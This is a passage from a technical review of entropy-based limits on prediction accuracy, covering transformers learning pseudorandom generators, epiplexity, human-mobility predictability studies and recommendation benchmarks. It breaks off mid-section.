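More recent theory suggests that the transformer design isn't the main obstacle. In *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?*, Akman, Feldman Starosta and colleagues (2026) proved that an optimally trained transformer gets arbitrarily close to the best possible forecast as its context window and training data grow. For stationary sources, the error depends on how much further the conditional entropy would fall if the model could also see events before its window. For some sources with hidden states,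 the error shrinks exponentially as the window gets longer.

These results assume that every hidden state can produce every event, which isn't true of the repeating sequence. They also assume optimal training, which the researchers approximate with a method from control theory. Ordinary training adjusts the model step by step to reduce its loss, and can stall before reaching the optimum.

### Transformers that learn pseudorandom numbers

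Many everyday generators aren't cryptographically secure, so a model might learn to predict them. One of the simplest is the linear congruential generator, which multiplies the last number by a, adds c, and keeps the remainder after division by m:

xₜ₊₁ = (a xₜ + c) mod m

*(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (Tao, Doshi and colleagues, 2025) trained transformers on many such sequences and tested them on values of a and c that were not in the training data. Every test sequence went through all m possible numbers before repeating, so its frequency entropy over a full cycle was the maximum, log₂ m. With m fixed at 2,048, a one-layer transformer learned the task. A two-layer model learned it for m up to 2³², about four billion.

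The models improved suddenly after a long plateau. They first learned to copy sequences that repeated within their context, and only much later to predict those that didn't, at which point accuracy on the test sequences also rose. Someone who had stopped training during the plateau would have concluded that the longer sequences were unpredictable.

The one-layer model learned to use repeating digits instead of algebra. When m is a power of two, the lowest binary digit of the numbers repeats every 2 steps, the next every 4, the next every 8, and so on. The model copies the lowest k digits from the number 2ᵏ steps earlier, then works out the higher ones from several earlier numbers. Its accuracy therefore jumps at the 2nd, 4th, 8th and 16th numbers and at each later power of two. Algebra needs only three consecutive numbers when m is a known power of two, because the differences between them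 determine a, and c follows. The true uncertainty after three numbers is therefore always 0, but the context that the transformers needed for 100% accuracy grew roughly as the fourth root of m.

The base used to write the numbers also affected how much context the models needed, even though changing the base doesn't change the information in a number. When m varied between sequences, the models needed less context for values of m that were powers of two if the numbers were split into base-256 digits, and less for powers of three if the base was 243.

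In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) trained models on permuted congruential generators, which include the default generator in the numerical library NumPy. These generators update a hidden number by the same formula, then scramble its binary digits and output only half of them. In the main tests, the hidden number had 16 binary digits and the output had 8, giving 256 event types. The training data contained about a million sequences of 513 numbers each. Separate models for each type of generator reached nearly 100% accuracy on new sequences after seeing 128 numbers. In a simpler test without scrambling, where the output was only the top binary digit of the hidden number, accuracy reached 95% by the 256th event, compared with 50% for guessing.

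For the type of generator that they studied at several sizes, the context needed for 90% accuracy was half the square root of m:

| Size of hidden number | Event types | Context needed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 binary digits | 128 | 64 numbers |
| 16 | 256 | 128 |
| 18 | 512 | 256 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 512 |
| 22 | 2,048 | 1,024 |

The information needed to identify the generator hardly changes across these rows. With 16 digits, there are 2¹⁴ suitable values of a, 2¹⁵ of c and 2¹⁶ starting points, which makes 45 bits of uncertainty. Each output carries at most 8 bits, so at least six outputs are needed, as in all the other rows. A solver with unlimited computing time would need few more. NumPy's generator has a 128-digit hidden number, so if the trend continued, a transformer would need a context of about 9 × 10¹⁸ numbers.

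Models became hard to train at 20 digits. A model that started from random weights was only 4% accurate after 75,000 training steps, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Models that started from the weights of one trained on 18-digit generators, and saw a few smaller examples early in training, avoided this plateau and passed 90%. The sequences had the same entropy and the same limit on accuracy in both cases, but the order of training determined whether the model learned them. Tao and Barkeshli left cryptographically secure generators to future work.

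### Near the ceiling without the right rule

A model can also come close to the best possible accuracy without learning the rule that generated the data. Peters and colleagues trained networks to predict a final bit from noisy earlier bits, then tested them on strings with and without noise. For rules chosen at random, transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on the noisy strings but typically failed on the noiseless ones.

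A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the final bit is 1 only if three earlier bits are all 1s, and noise flips each earlier bit with probability 0.25. When all three noisy bits are 1s, the chance that the original bits were too is 0.75³, or about 42%, so the best guess is still 0. Always guessing 0 is therefore the best strategy on noisy data, and it is right 87.5% of the time. Applying the true rule to the noisy bits would be right only 85.5% of the time. Training on noisy data thus favours always guessing 0, which is still right 87.5% of the time on clean data, where the true rule would be right 100% of the time.

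Peters and colleagues attribute the failures partly to transformers' bias toward simple functions, whose output rarely changes when one input bit changes. This bias helps transformers handle noise when the true rule is also the best rule for noisy data, as it is for parity and for the majority of an odd number of bits. To test this explanation, they built a task in which a wrong solution scored about as well as the true rule on noisy data, and transformers learned the wrong solution. Adding a term to the training loss allowed them to escape it. So if a log contains recording errors, a model may get the best possible score on that log and still predict error-free events less well than it could.

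### Losing accuracy on a simple cycle

Too much context can be a problem as well. Bollig, Függer and colleagues (2026), in *Promoting Simple Agents*, compared models on short repeating patterns, including AAABBB over and over. They calculated the best possible accuracy for each number of past events that a model could see, which they call the window. Apart from the symbol that ends each sequence, the values for AAABBB are:

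| Window | Conditional entropy | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 event | 0.918 bits | 66.7% |
| 2 events | 0.667 bits | 66.7% |
| 3 or more | 0 bits | 100% |

With moderate windows, all the models reached the best possible accuracy. With windows longer than 16 events, the transformer's accuracy began to fall, while the LSTM's stayed level. The extra events can't have made the task harder in principle, since a forecaster could ignore all but the last three. Bollig and colleagues suggest that the transformer's attention, which weighs earlier events, did not stay reliably on the relevant ones.

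This is weak evidence about transformers in general, because the one tested was tiny. It had one layer, one attention head and only as many internal dimensions as there were symbols, while the LSTM had two layers of 128 units. Across all the patterns, Bollig and colleagues found that both types of neural network could be unstable as the window changed, and that simple tables of what followed each short context were more consistent. Such a table is close to ideal for a short cycle with two event types, because it has few entries and each gets plenty of data.

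### Benchmarks with a known minimum error

Large random state machines make a harder test. In *Complexity-calibrated Benchmarks for Machine Learning Reveal When Next-Generation Reservoir Computer Predictions Succeed*, Marzen, Riechers and Crutchfield (2023) generated sequences from such machines and derived the minimum error from the machines themselves. They tested several recurrent networks, which process a sequence one event at a time. One was a "next-generation" reservoir computer. Reservoir computers are recurrent networks that are easy to train, and the next-generation version uses only a fixed number of past events.

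On sequences with long memory, the reservoir computer's error was at least about 60% above the minimum, even with a reasonably long window. If the minimum error were 10%, its error would be at least 16%. The researchers derived the 60% figure from Fano's inequality, using the conditional entropy given the events in the window to calculate the lowest error that any forecaster with that window could achieve. More training would not remove this gap, because the missing information is outside the window.

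A more powerful recurrent network, which can in principle carry information forward for as long as it needs, still had an error roughly 50% above the minimum. The information was available, so the network must have failed to learn how to store or use it. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model lacked the information or failed to learn to use it, but comparing that accuracy with the highest possible for the model's window does.

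### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Finzi and colleagues propose replacing entropy with two numbers that depend on how much computation a learner has. Consider all programs that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T. For each program, add its own length in bits to the expected number of bits needed to store the data using its probabilities:

total = program length + expected log loss over the whole dataset

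Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy are both measured using the program that has the smallest total of length and expected log loss among those that run within a given time limit. The program's length is the epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with that time limit can extract. Its expected log loss is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to that learner.

For example, suppose only two programs fit within the limit. One is 1,000 bits long and uses 0.9 bits per event, and the other is 50,000 bits long and uses 0.8. For a million events, the totals are 901,000 and 850,000 bits, so the longer program has the smaller total. The epiplexity is 50,000 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 800,000. For 100,000 events, the totals are 91,000 and 130,000 bits, so the shorter program has the smaller total and the epiplexity is 1,000 bits. Epiplexity therefore depends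 on the amount of data as well as on the computing time.

Coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program describes them as well as any longer one. The sequence ABABAB… has little of either. Finzi and colleagues proved that, for any efficient learner, the output of a secure pseudorandom generator resembles coin tosses on both measures. For example, a million output bits from a 256-bit seed have a Shannon entropy of at most 256 bits but a time-bounded entropy of nearly a million bits.

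#### Measuring them

Nobody can search all programs, so the researchers train neural networks of different sizes and look for the smallest total at each computing budget. The time-bounded entropy is the log loss on new data, scaled up to the size of the dataset.

A quick way to estimate epiplexity is to add up the differences between the loss at each training step and the final loss. If the loss falls steadily from 2 bits to 1 bit per event over 400 events and then stays level, the difference averages half a bit over those 400 events, so the estimate is 200 bits. On coin tosses the loss never falls, and on ABABAB… it falls almost at once, so both estimates are small.

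The more rigorous method trains a second network, the student, on data generated by the first. At each step, it calculates how many more bits are needed to encode the first network's output using the student's probabilities than using the first network's own. The sum of these extra bits is the length of a description from which anyone could rebuild the student. This method takes 2 to 10 times as long as the quick one. The quick estimates were usually several times larger, but the two methods mostly ranked datasets in a similar order. The quick estimates are therefore more useful for comparing datasets than as absolute values.

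#### What the experiments found

One experiment used cellular automata. These are rows of cells that are either on or off, and a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its own current state and its two neighbours' states. Transformers saw a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. The answer is fully determined, so the conditional entropy is 0 for every rule:

| Rule | Training loss | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
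|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | fell quickly, then levelled off | low | low |
| 30 | no progress | maximal | almost none |
| 54 | kept falling slowly | medium | high |

Transformers learned to predict the output of Rule 30 either 4 or 8 steps ahead. With 8 steps, they matched the true entropy when predicting the later row from the earlier one, but not when working backwards. For a forecaster with unlimited computation, the total uncertainty about the two rows would be the same in either order.

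In another test, the model had to predict the row four steps later with up to five cells of the starting row hidden. The loss settled at the true entropy, one bit for each hidden cell. But the computation needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as if the model had to check every combination of their values. A source with slightly more entropy therefore took much more computation to learn.

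The researchers could also make the task much easier by changing how they posed it. For rule 54, they had some transformers directly predict the row 64 steps ahead, while others also wrote out the row after every fourth step. Above a certain computing budget, the step-by-step models suddenly did better, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply. This is probably because they could simulate the short rule itself, while the direct models needed many approximate shortcuts.

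Most of the information in real data looked random to the models, including over 99% of it in a collection of small images. Text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games. Both random information and epiplexity were higher when chess records gave the final board before the moves than when the moves came first. Models trained on these harder records were later better at judging who was ahead in a position, but no better at chess puzzles. Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that what a model learned will be useful elsewhere.

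Neither measure distinguishes a sequence that only looks random from one that is random. Each gives the same result for Rule 30 after 48 steps as for a row of coin tosses, although the highest possible prediction accuracy is 100% for Rule 30 and 50% per cell for the coin tosses.

### Low entropy that is hard to use, and high estimates that a model removes

A rule-generated sequence can have low true entropy and still be hard to predict, as with the output of a cryptographically secure pseudorandom generator. A high entropy estimate also doesn't prove that prediction is impossible, because the estimator may have missed a pattern that another model could learn.

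Only someone who knows the source could mistakenly expect an easy task. Given only a record of a secure generator's output, a sound estimator would report about 1 bit per event, because it has no more access to the seed than any other program. A low estimate based on new events gives more reason to expect an easy task, because it comes from a model that can forecast them. If the model's log loss is L bits and we draw each guess at random from its probabilities, we will on average be right at least 2^(−L) of the time, or 71% at 0.5 bits. This doesn't apply to plug-in estimates from the same record, which can be low just because there are too few data.

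Overestimating entropy is the greater danger with recorded data. For 512 outputs from the generator with 256 event types, the plug-in frequency entropy is typically about 7.6 bits, which Fano's equation converts to a 12% ceiling on prediction accuracy. Correcting for the short record raises the entropy estimate to about 8 bits and lowers the ceiling to 0.4%, yet trained transformers predicted the next output correctly nearly 100% of the time.

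The transformers had also learned from a million other sequences, but an estimator that counts contexts would still have failed with all of that data. It would need contexts of at least six numbers to find the pattern. About 3 × 10¹⁴ such contexts are possible, and the training data contained only about 5 × 10⁸ numbers. The transformers succeeded with this much data because they learned a rule that applies to contexts they had never seen.

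A high entropy estimate is therefore only evidence that one particular method predicted the sequence poorly. There is stronger evidence that the sequence is hard to predict if the estimate stays high with other types of model, with other ways of writing the events, or when a long prediction is split into steps, though no test can rule out an undiscovered rule.

### Was entropy ever meant to measure learning effort?

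The theorems that link entropy to accuracy assume that the true probabilities are known. None of the experiments contradicts them, because no model beat a ceiling calculated from those probabilities. Entropy isn't meant to measure the computation that prediction requires, so leaving it out is not a flaw.

People who calculate entropy before training a model usually want to know whether a better model is worth building. This depends on how much of the gap between current accuracy and the ceiling a model could close with a reasonable amount of compute. The 20-digit generator and a secure generator that outputs single bits both have an entropy rate of 0, but they differ in this respect. The gap for the 20-digit generator was 96 percentage points, and a better starting point closed most of it. The secure generator has a gap of 50 points, and a model is unlikely to close any of it with a reasonable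 amount of compute.

The objection also applies only to the true entropy. An estimate of it comes from a program with limited data and computing time, so it reflects what that program could learn, even if no one intended it to.

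## Records of human movement

With recorded data, researchers can only compare an estimated accuracy ceiling with the accuracy of real models. They have done this most thoroughly with records of where people go. A 2010 study of phone records set the pattern for this work and did much to make entropy a standard measure of predictability.

### The 93% ceiling

*Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2010) used three months of billing records from a mobile phone company. Whenever someone used a phone, the company recorded the nearest tower, which on average covered about 3 square kilometres. From about 10 million customers, the researchers chose 50,000 who used their phones at least once every two hours on average and visited more than two locations. Each event was a person's location in one hour, and the event types were the towers that person had visited.

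The company had no location for someone who wasn't using the phone, so a typical person's record was missing 70% of its hours. Song and colleagues measured how the entropy estimate changed with the share of missing hours and extrapolated to a complete record. They tested this method on 100 people whose location was known every hour, then dropped the 5,000 people with the most gaps, which left 45,000.

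"Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility" reports three entropies for each person. The random entropy, log₂ of the number of places visited, was typically about 6 bits, equivalent to 64 equally likely places. The frequency entropy gave ceilings on prediction accuracy that varied widely and were most often around 30%. The match-length entropy was typically only 0.8 bits, which Fano's equation converts to a ceiling of 93% for 64 places.

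The ceiling on predictability was close to 93% for nearly everyone and never below 80%. It was about the same for people who regularly covered hundreds of kilometres as for those who stayed within 10. Song and colleagues found this similarity more surprising than the 93% itself. Part of the explanation is that, when entropy is low, large relative differences in entropy produce only small differences in the ceiling given by Fano's equation. With 64 places, tripling the entropy from 0.4 to 1.2 bits lowers the ceiling only from 97% to 89%.

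The study didn't test a forecaster, and an entropy of 0.8 bits is also compatible with a best possible accuracy of 60%. The researchers did calculate that people were at their most usual place for that hour of the week about 70% of the time on average, and 90% at night. If the entropy estimates are right, the best possible accuracy for a typical person was therefore between about 70% and 93%. Public accounts were simpler, as in the title of Northeastern University's *Human behavior is 93 percent predictable, research shows* (2010).

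The first large test of whether models could reach the limit of predictability estimated from entropy seemed to confirm the method. *Approaching the limit of predictability in human mobility* (Lu, Wetter and colleagues, 2013) used phone records of 500,000 people in Côte d'Ivoire and estimated that a person's next location could be predicted at most 88% of the time. Its Markov models, which predict the next location from one or a few previous ones, were right 87% of the time for people with stationary patterns and 95% of the time for the others.

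The second figure is above the ceiling, and the average over everyone would be too if more than one person in eight belonged to the second group. The less stable group was easier to predict. This is possible because someone who moves house once, for example, has a non-stationary record but is still nearly always in the same place as the day before.

### Guessing that nobody moves

Hour by hour, people mostly stay where they are. Suppose someone has five places. Every half hour, this person stays put with probability 0.95 and otherwise goes to one of the other four places, all equally likely. We can ask where the person will be after various intervals, or which different place comes next:

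| Question | Entropy | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Where in half an hour? | 0.39 bits | 95% |
| Where in one hour? | 0.65 bits | 90% |
| Where in four hours? | 1.55 bits | 68% |
| Which different place next? | 2 bits | 25% |

The person's behaviour is the same in every row. In the first three rows, the best forecast is always "no change". About three quarters of the half-hour entropy is uncertainty about whether the person will move, and the rest is about where. The last row leaves out the waiting and covers only the destination, which is completely random in this example.

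*An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility* (Ikanovic and Mollgaard, 2016) measured this effect with location data from the phones of 604 participants, mostly students, in Copenhagen. With hourly steps and squares 1.7 km wide, similar to the resolution of the 2010 study, it estimated a ceiling of 95.5% on prediction accuracy. Always guessing that the person would stay in the same square was right 88.3% of the time. In squares 400 metres wide, the same guess was right 70% of the time with four-hour steps and 91% with 15-minute steps.

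The researchers grouped nearby locations where a person had stood still and counted a group as a place if the person had spent at least an hour there in total. They then removed consecutive repeats of the same place, so that a morning at home followed by an afternoon at work became two events. The upper limit on how often the next different place could be predicted correctly was 71.1%. This limit changed by only a few percentage points when they varied how close together the locations in a group had to be. A Markov model that predicted the place that had most often followed the current one was right 39.8% of the time.

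The ceiling on prediction accuracy, which Song and colleagues called "the fundamental limit for each individual's predictability", depends on the prediction task as well as the person. The same people can have a ceiling of 95% for one task and 71% for another.

### Smaller places and fewer candidates

Smith, Wieser and colleagues (2014), in *A Refined Limit on the Predictability of Human Mobility*, varied both the time step and the size of a place. They used GPS records from GeoLife, a public collection recorded mainly in Beijing, and analysed only movement during trips, which excludes most of the time people spend stationary. They also compared upper limits on predictability calculated from the number of all visited places with limits calculated from the smaller number of places reachable in one step.

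| Area of one place | Time step | Ceiling, all visited places | Ceiling, reachable places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 633,388 m² | 5 minutes | 94.9% | 92.2% |
| 633,388 m² | 1 hour | 78.2% | 67.7% |
| 9,896 m² | 5 minutes | 85.8% | 74.5% |
| 9,896 m² | 1 hour | 68.1% | 44.7% |
| 618 m² | 5 minutes | 75.0% | 43.4% |
| 618 m² | 1 hour | 59.9% | 22.8% |

Both ceilings fall as places get smaller and time steps get longer. Limiting the candidates matters most for small places, where the two counts differ most. At the finest spatial resolution, it lowers the ceiling by 31 to 37 points without changing the entropy estimate.

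Leaving out stationary periods also lowers the ceiling on predictability. Smith and colleagues quote results by Lin and colleagues, who used the same collection with places of about 350,000 m² and found ceilings of about 98.5% with five-minute steps and 91.7% with hourly ones. Smith's group left out the stationary periods and, for places of similar size, found 93% to 95% and 74% to 78%, even before limiting the candidates for the next place.

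The lowest values in the table are also the least reliable. Only 42 of the 182 people had enough data for a usable entropy estimate, and the 22.8% comes from seven of them. The researchers removed people whose estimate was higher than the maximum possible entropy, but an estimate just below the maximum could still be much too high. Counting only recorded moves can also make the candidate set too small and the ceiling too low, since a person may go somewhere new.

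### Visits to new places

A forecaster that chooses only among places a person has already visited is wrong at every first visit, however regular the other trips are. If one move in five goes somewhere new, the forecaster's accuracy can't exceed 80%. First visits also raise the match-length estimate of entropy, because each has the shortest possible match length, 1.

Cuttone, Lehmann and González (2016), in *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility*, studied more than 400 people for three months to a year. They too found that the next place was harder to predict than the location in the next time step. They treated predicting whether someone is about to visit a new place as a separate problem.

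In *Explaining human mobility predictions through a pattern matching algorithm*, Smolak, Rohm and Sila-Nowicka (2022) analysed phone records of 500 people in London, each covering about a month. With places about the size of a building, the average record had 76 stops at 27 different places, so roughly 36% of stops were first visits. A forecaster that could only predict places the person had already visited would therefore be right at most about 64% of the time over the whole month. With places the size of a district, the average person visited only 10 different places, and the limit would be about 87%. First visits become rarer as the record gets longer, so the limit is higher near the end of the month.

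### Comparing accuracy person by person

Average ceilings on prediction accuracy don't show whether entropy can identify which people are hard to predict. Smolak and colleagues compared each person's ceiling with the accuracy of several models, trained on the first 80% of that person's record and tested on the rest. The most accurate model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, but it was only slightly better than a neural network.

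| Task | Scale of places | Average ceiling | Random forest accuracy | Share of tests above the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next time step | 33 m | 95.7% | 89.3% | 8.5% |
| Next time step | 204 m | 95.9% | 90.9% | 11.1% |
| Next time step | 1,688 m | 97.3% | 94.8% | 27.0% |
| Next different place | 33 m | 59.9% | 40.1% | 6.7% |
| Next different place | 204 m | 68.3% | 47.7% | 6.3% |
| Next different place | 1,688 m | 72.9% | 60.6% | 25.3% |

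People with higher ceilings tended to be easier to predict. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order and 0 if they are unrelated, was between 0.62 and 0.75 for ceiling and accuracy. The ceiling explained about 40% of the differences in accuracy between people when the task was to predict the next different place. In Copenhagen, Ikanovic and Mollgaard found a weaker correlation of 0.49 between the ceiling and the accuracy of their Markov model.

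These correlations come from comparing people on the same task. Putting both tasks in one chart would make the correlation look stronger, because predicting the next time step has higher ceilings and higher accuracies. The increase would show only that "no change" is easy to predict, which we already know without calculating entropy.

Teixeira and colleagues had proposed measuring how often a person stays put between time steps and how many events there are per distinct place. In the London data, these two measures together explained 81% of the variation in the ceiling on prediction accuracy for the next time step. They explained only 36% to 43% of the variation in the accuracy that models achieved, so other factors also affect how predictable a person is.

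Smolak and colleagues also designed measures of how closely the last part of a record resembles the earlier part. When models predicted the next time step, these measures explained up to 90% of the differences in accuracy. But calculating them requires the events that the model is supposed to predict, so they can explain a model's accuracy only afterwards.

### Models that beat the ceiling

A model can beat a true ceiling only by luck, and luck explains some of the London cases. A fifth of 76 stops is only about 15 test events. A forecaster that is right 40% of the time in the long run will score above 60% on 15 events about 3% of the time. Smolak and colleagues also tested completely random sequences, from which no model can learn anything useful. Accuracy was still above the estimated ceiling in 7% to 16% of cases, depending on the model.

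Another reason the researchers give is that the ceiling describes the whole record, while the accuracy describes only its last part. Some people stayed in one place throughout the test period, so even always guessing the most visited place was 100% accurate. The researchers conclude that nobody should compare the two numbers. That conclusion is too strong for stationary sources, where a ceiling for the whole record also holds on average for its last part. But a month of someone's life may contain a holiday or a new job, which can make the last week much easier or harder to predict than the rest.

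Luck can't explain the larger differences that Kulkarni, Mahalunkar and colleagues (2019), in *Examining the Limits of Predictability of Human Mobility*, found in three collections of location records. The task was to predict the next different place:

| Records | Entropy estimate | Estimated ceiling | Markov model, two places of history | Best neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon | 6.63 bits | 50% | 47% | 76% |
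| Lake Geneva | 5.08 bits | 65% | 70% | 78% |
| Beijing | 7.77 bits | 43% | 40% | 70% |

Fano's equation can also be used to check the entropy estimates, because a model's accuracy sets an upper limit on the entropy. The Lyon records contain 2,651 places. If a model picks the right one 76% of the time, the entropy can't be more than about 3.5 bits, but the estimate was 6.63 bits. Either the estimate is far too high or the accuracy and the entropy describe different things.

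Kulkarni and colleagues argue that the usual method of estimating predictability assumes that only recent visits matter, when where someone goes next can also depend on visits far in the past (long-range dependence). The method therefore misses patterns that recurrent neural networks can learn, they argue. As evidence, they show that the information one location gives about another falls slowly as the number of events between them grows, as it does in written language.

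The ceiling on predictability still holds under long-range dependence, because the entropy rate accounts for the entire past. But a match-length estimator may need a very long record before long-range patterns repeat often enough to lower its entropy estimate. Long-range dependence is therefore one possible cause of a biased estimate rather than an alternative explanation to bias.

It also can't be the full explanation, since the Markov model beat the Lake Geneva ceiling using only two places of history. The evidence for long-range dependence also has a weakness. The researchers joined many people's records into one sequence, so two events from the same stretch usually belong to the same person. If no two people shared any places, one event would identify the person and so give information about much later events, even if each person moved at random.

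The comparison is also uneven because Kulkarni and colleagues calculated one ceiling for each whole collection but averaged accuracy across people. Suppose one person makes 900 moves and has a true ceiling of 40%, while nine others make 100 moves each and have a ceiling of 80%. The ceiling is 60% when averaged over all 1,800 moves, but 76% when averaged over the ten people. Forecasts that reached every person's ceiling would therefore appear to beat the pooled ceiling by 16 points. Han and colleagues noticed a similar problem when they joined car trips of different lengths, and concluded that simply joining them doesn't give a valid limit on average accuracy.

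A smaller problem is the rule for the end of the record. When the rest of the record was a repeat, Kulkarni and colleagues set the match length to zero, which raises the entropy estimate. For ABABABAB, this rule gives 3 bits instead of the 1.09 calculated earlier. The effect is small in a long, irregular record but can be large in a short, regular one.

The study in Côte d'Ivoire may combine several of these problems. According to Kulkarni and colleagues, it covered five months and used only the last location of each day, which for most people is home. A Markov model can easily predict that location, but about 150 events per person are too few to estimate entropy accurately. Even someone who spent every night in the same place would get a match-length estimate of about 0.19 bits instead of 0.

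Biased estimates and mismatched comparisons are enough to explain how models could exceed these ceilings, though the published figures don't show how much each contributed. None of the results contradicts Fano's inequality.

### How close current models are

On the London records, the random forest was 3 to 6 points below the average ceiling for the next time step and 12 to 21 points below it for the next different place. In their review, Xu and colleagues suggest using such gaps to decide whether a better algorithm is worth the effort. By that rule, the effort is better spent on predicting the next different place. But the Fano ceiling can be too high even when the entropy is known exactly, so part of the gap may be impossible to close. The estimated ceiling can also be too low, since some models have beaten it, and then the real gap is larger.

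Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *A refined maximum predictability for next location prediction with fusion knowledge*, seek a better estimate by replacing match lengths with simple counts. They calculate a ceiling from each of four kinds of information: how often a person visits each place, where the person goes from each place, where the person goes at each time, and the last two combined. They take the highest of the four. When almost nothing repeats, they assume an accuracy of 1/m for m places instead of treating each single observation as certain. On simulated data with known ceilings, the average error was 0.06, which was 68% lower than with the classical method.

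Huang and colleagues give the example of a delivery round that returns to the depot after every address: depot, address 1, depot, address 2 and so on. The returns to the depot are completely predictable, so the ceiling is at least 50%, but the usual method gives 37%. The error arises because every address is new, which keeps the matches short in the match-length estimator. Huang and colleagues attribute it to the missing times, but a forecaster can predict each return to the depot from the order of the stops alone.

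The new estimate isn't a guaranteed upper limit, because it uses at most one previous place and a model that uses more could exceed it. Huang and colleagues also built a forecasting model that uses whichever kind of information works best for each person, and report that it was about as accurate as deep learning models. As with the language models compared earlier, both kinds of model could be close to the true limit, or both could be missing the same patterns.

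## Recommendation data and business process logs

Online shops and offices also record sequences of events, and researchers have trained many forecasting models on them. We can therefore check whether models predict well on datasets with low entropy estimates. In one comparison of recommendation datasets, ranking them by entropy was a good guide to how well models predicted them, although it isn't clear what the estimate measured. In a comparison of business process logs, no model could predict the log with the lowest entropy well.

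### Limits for a list of suggestions

Early work on purchases borrowed its method from research on human movement. *Predictability limits in session-based next item recommendation* (Järv, 2019) studied sessions, which are single visits to a site. According to *Limits of Predictability in Top-N Recommendation* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), Järv applied the entropy method to the choices in these sessions and also counted the test items that appeared for the first time. Like first visits to new places, these items limit the score of a model that learns only from past choices, however many items it suggests.

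The entropy method was designed for a single guess, but shops recommend several items at once. The 2023 paper considers a simple fix: subtracting the length of the list from the number of candidates in Fano's equation. With 1,000 items and 7 bits of entropy, the ceiling on accuracy is 39% for one guess. Subtracting 20 from the 1,000 leaves it at 39%, which can't be right for a list of 20. The paper concludes that the existing theory can't handle lists, and instead uses the method described earlier, which assumes fixed ratios between the top probabilities.

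But the simple fix fails only because it leaves out the uncertainty about which item on the list comes next. The inequality for several guesses includes that term and gives a ceiling of 68% for 20 guesses.

### Eleven recommendation datasets

In their 2026 work on recommendation, Xu and colleagues trained 18 kinds of model on 11 public datasets and kept the best test score for each dataset:

| Dataset | People | Items | Events per person | Best Hit@1 | Best Hit@20 |
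|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (education) | 575 | 211,397 | 1,415 | 41.5% | 73.2% |
| Bridge (education) | 1,146 | 208,232 | 3,217 | 45.5% | 68.0% |
| MovieLens-1M (films) | 6,040 | 3,706 | 166 | 6.8% | 38.7% |
| Online Retail | 1,295 | 2,979 | 39 | 2.7% | 32.5% |
| MovieLens-20M | 121,191 | 25,732 | 145 | 4.8% | 28.7% |
| LastFM (music) | 1,892 | 12,523 | 46 | 9.3% | 25.3% |
| MovieLens-100K | 943 | 1,682 | 106 | 1.8% | 24.6% |
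| Personality (user study) | 44 | 16,408 | 1,136 | 0% | 18.2% |
| AOTM (playlists) | 102 | 1,962 | 20 | 0% | 14.9% |
| TaFeng (groceries) | 32,266 | 23,812 | 23 | 0.9% | 13.2% |
| Delicious (bookmarks) | 170 | 10,345 | 65 | 0% | 2.2% |

They then ranked the datasets by four estimates of predictability and compared each ranking with the ranking by best Hit@20:

| Estimate | Rank correlation with best Hit@20 |
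|---|---|
| Entropy floor, 2^(−H) | 0.914 |
| Fano ceiling, C = whole catalogue | 0.864 |
| Fano ceiling, C = most types seen after any one item | 0.536 |
| Permutation entropy | −0.10 |

Permutation entropy looks at whether successive numbers rise or fall. Item numbers are only labels, so it is no surprise that this failed.

The first result is better than the correlation of 0.65 we get from ranking the datasets by events per person alone.

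The lead over the Fano ceiling is much less certain. Moving one dataset three places in an otherwise perfect ranking of 11 lowers the correlation by 0.055, more than the gap between 0.914 and 0.864. Even if the datasets were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the 0.914 correlation would run from roughly 0.69 to 0.98. They aren't, since three are versions of MovieLens and two come from the same education competition. The two education datasets also have by far the highest scores. If both estimates put them at the top, the correlations among the other nine datasets are only about 0.84 and 0.75.

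Some of the scores are uncertain too. The best Hit@20 on Personality equals 8 hits out of 44, which suggests one test event per person. With so few tests, the model's long-run score could be about 10% to 32%, a range that includes the scores of five other datasets. Choosing the best of 18 models by test score also makes small datasets look easier to predict than they are, because luck affects their scores more.

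### A single-guess floor compared with twenty guesses

The entropy floor is a lower bound on the best possible Hit@1, but Xu and colleagues compare it with Hit@20, following Järv. They chose Hit@20 because Hit@1 was often close to zero, and exactly zero on three datasets.

Hit@1 and Hit@20 can rank sources differently. If 40 items are equally likely, the best Hit@1 is 2.5% and the best Hit@20 is 50%. If one item has probability 0.3 and 10,000 others share the rest equally, the best Hit@1 is 30% and the best Hit@20 is barely higher. The first source has 5.3 bits of entropy and the second has 10.2, so entropy ranks the second as harder to predict, which agrees with Hit@20 but not with Hit@1. In the real data, the models' Hit@1 and Hit@20 have a rank correlation of 0.88, so this disagreement affects the ranking less than it could have.

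It matters more for the values themselves. The typical (root-mean-square) difference from the best Hit@20 was 0.175 for the entropy floor and 0.217 for the Fano ceiling. Guessing 31%, the average score, for every dataset would give 0.210. So the floor was only slightly closer to the scores than that constant guess, and the Fano ceiling was no closer.

Xu and colleagues also suggest that LastFM has room for better models, because its estimate is high compared with its score. In principle, this is a better argument than one based on a ceiling. An ideal forecaster's Hit@20 is at least as high as its Hit@1, which is at least as high as the floor, so a model that scores below a true floor can be improved on. But if the entropy estimate is too low, the calculated floor is too high, and a model that scores below it may have no room for improvement.

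### Which entropy did the study measure?

The paper describes its entropy estimates in two ways. Its algorithm uses sample entropy, which worked well in the paper's simulations for reasons specific to those simulations. Elsewhere, the paper says that its experiments used Lempel–Ziv-type estimators, such as match lengths. Both descriptions are hard to reconcile with the results on films.

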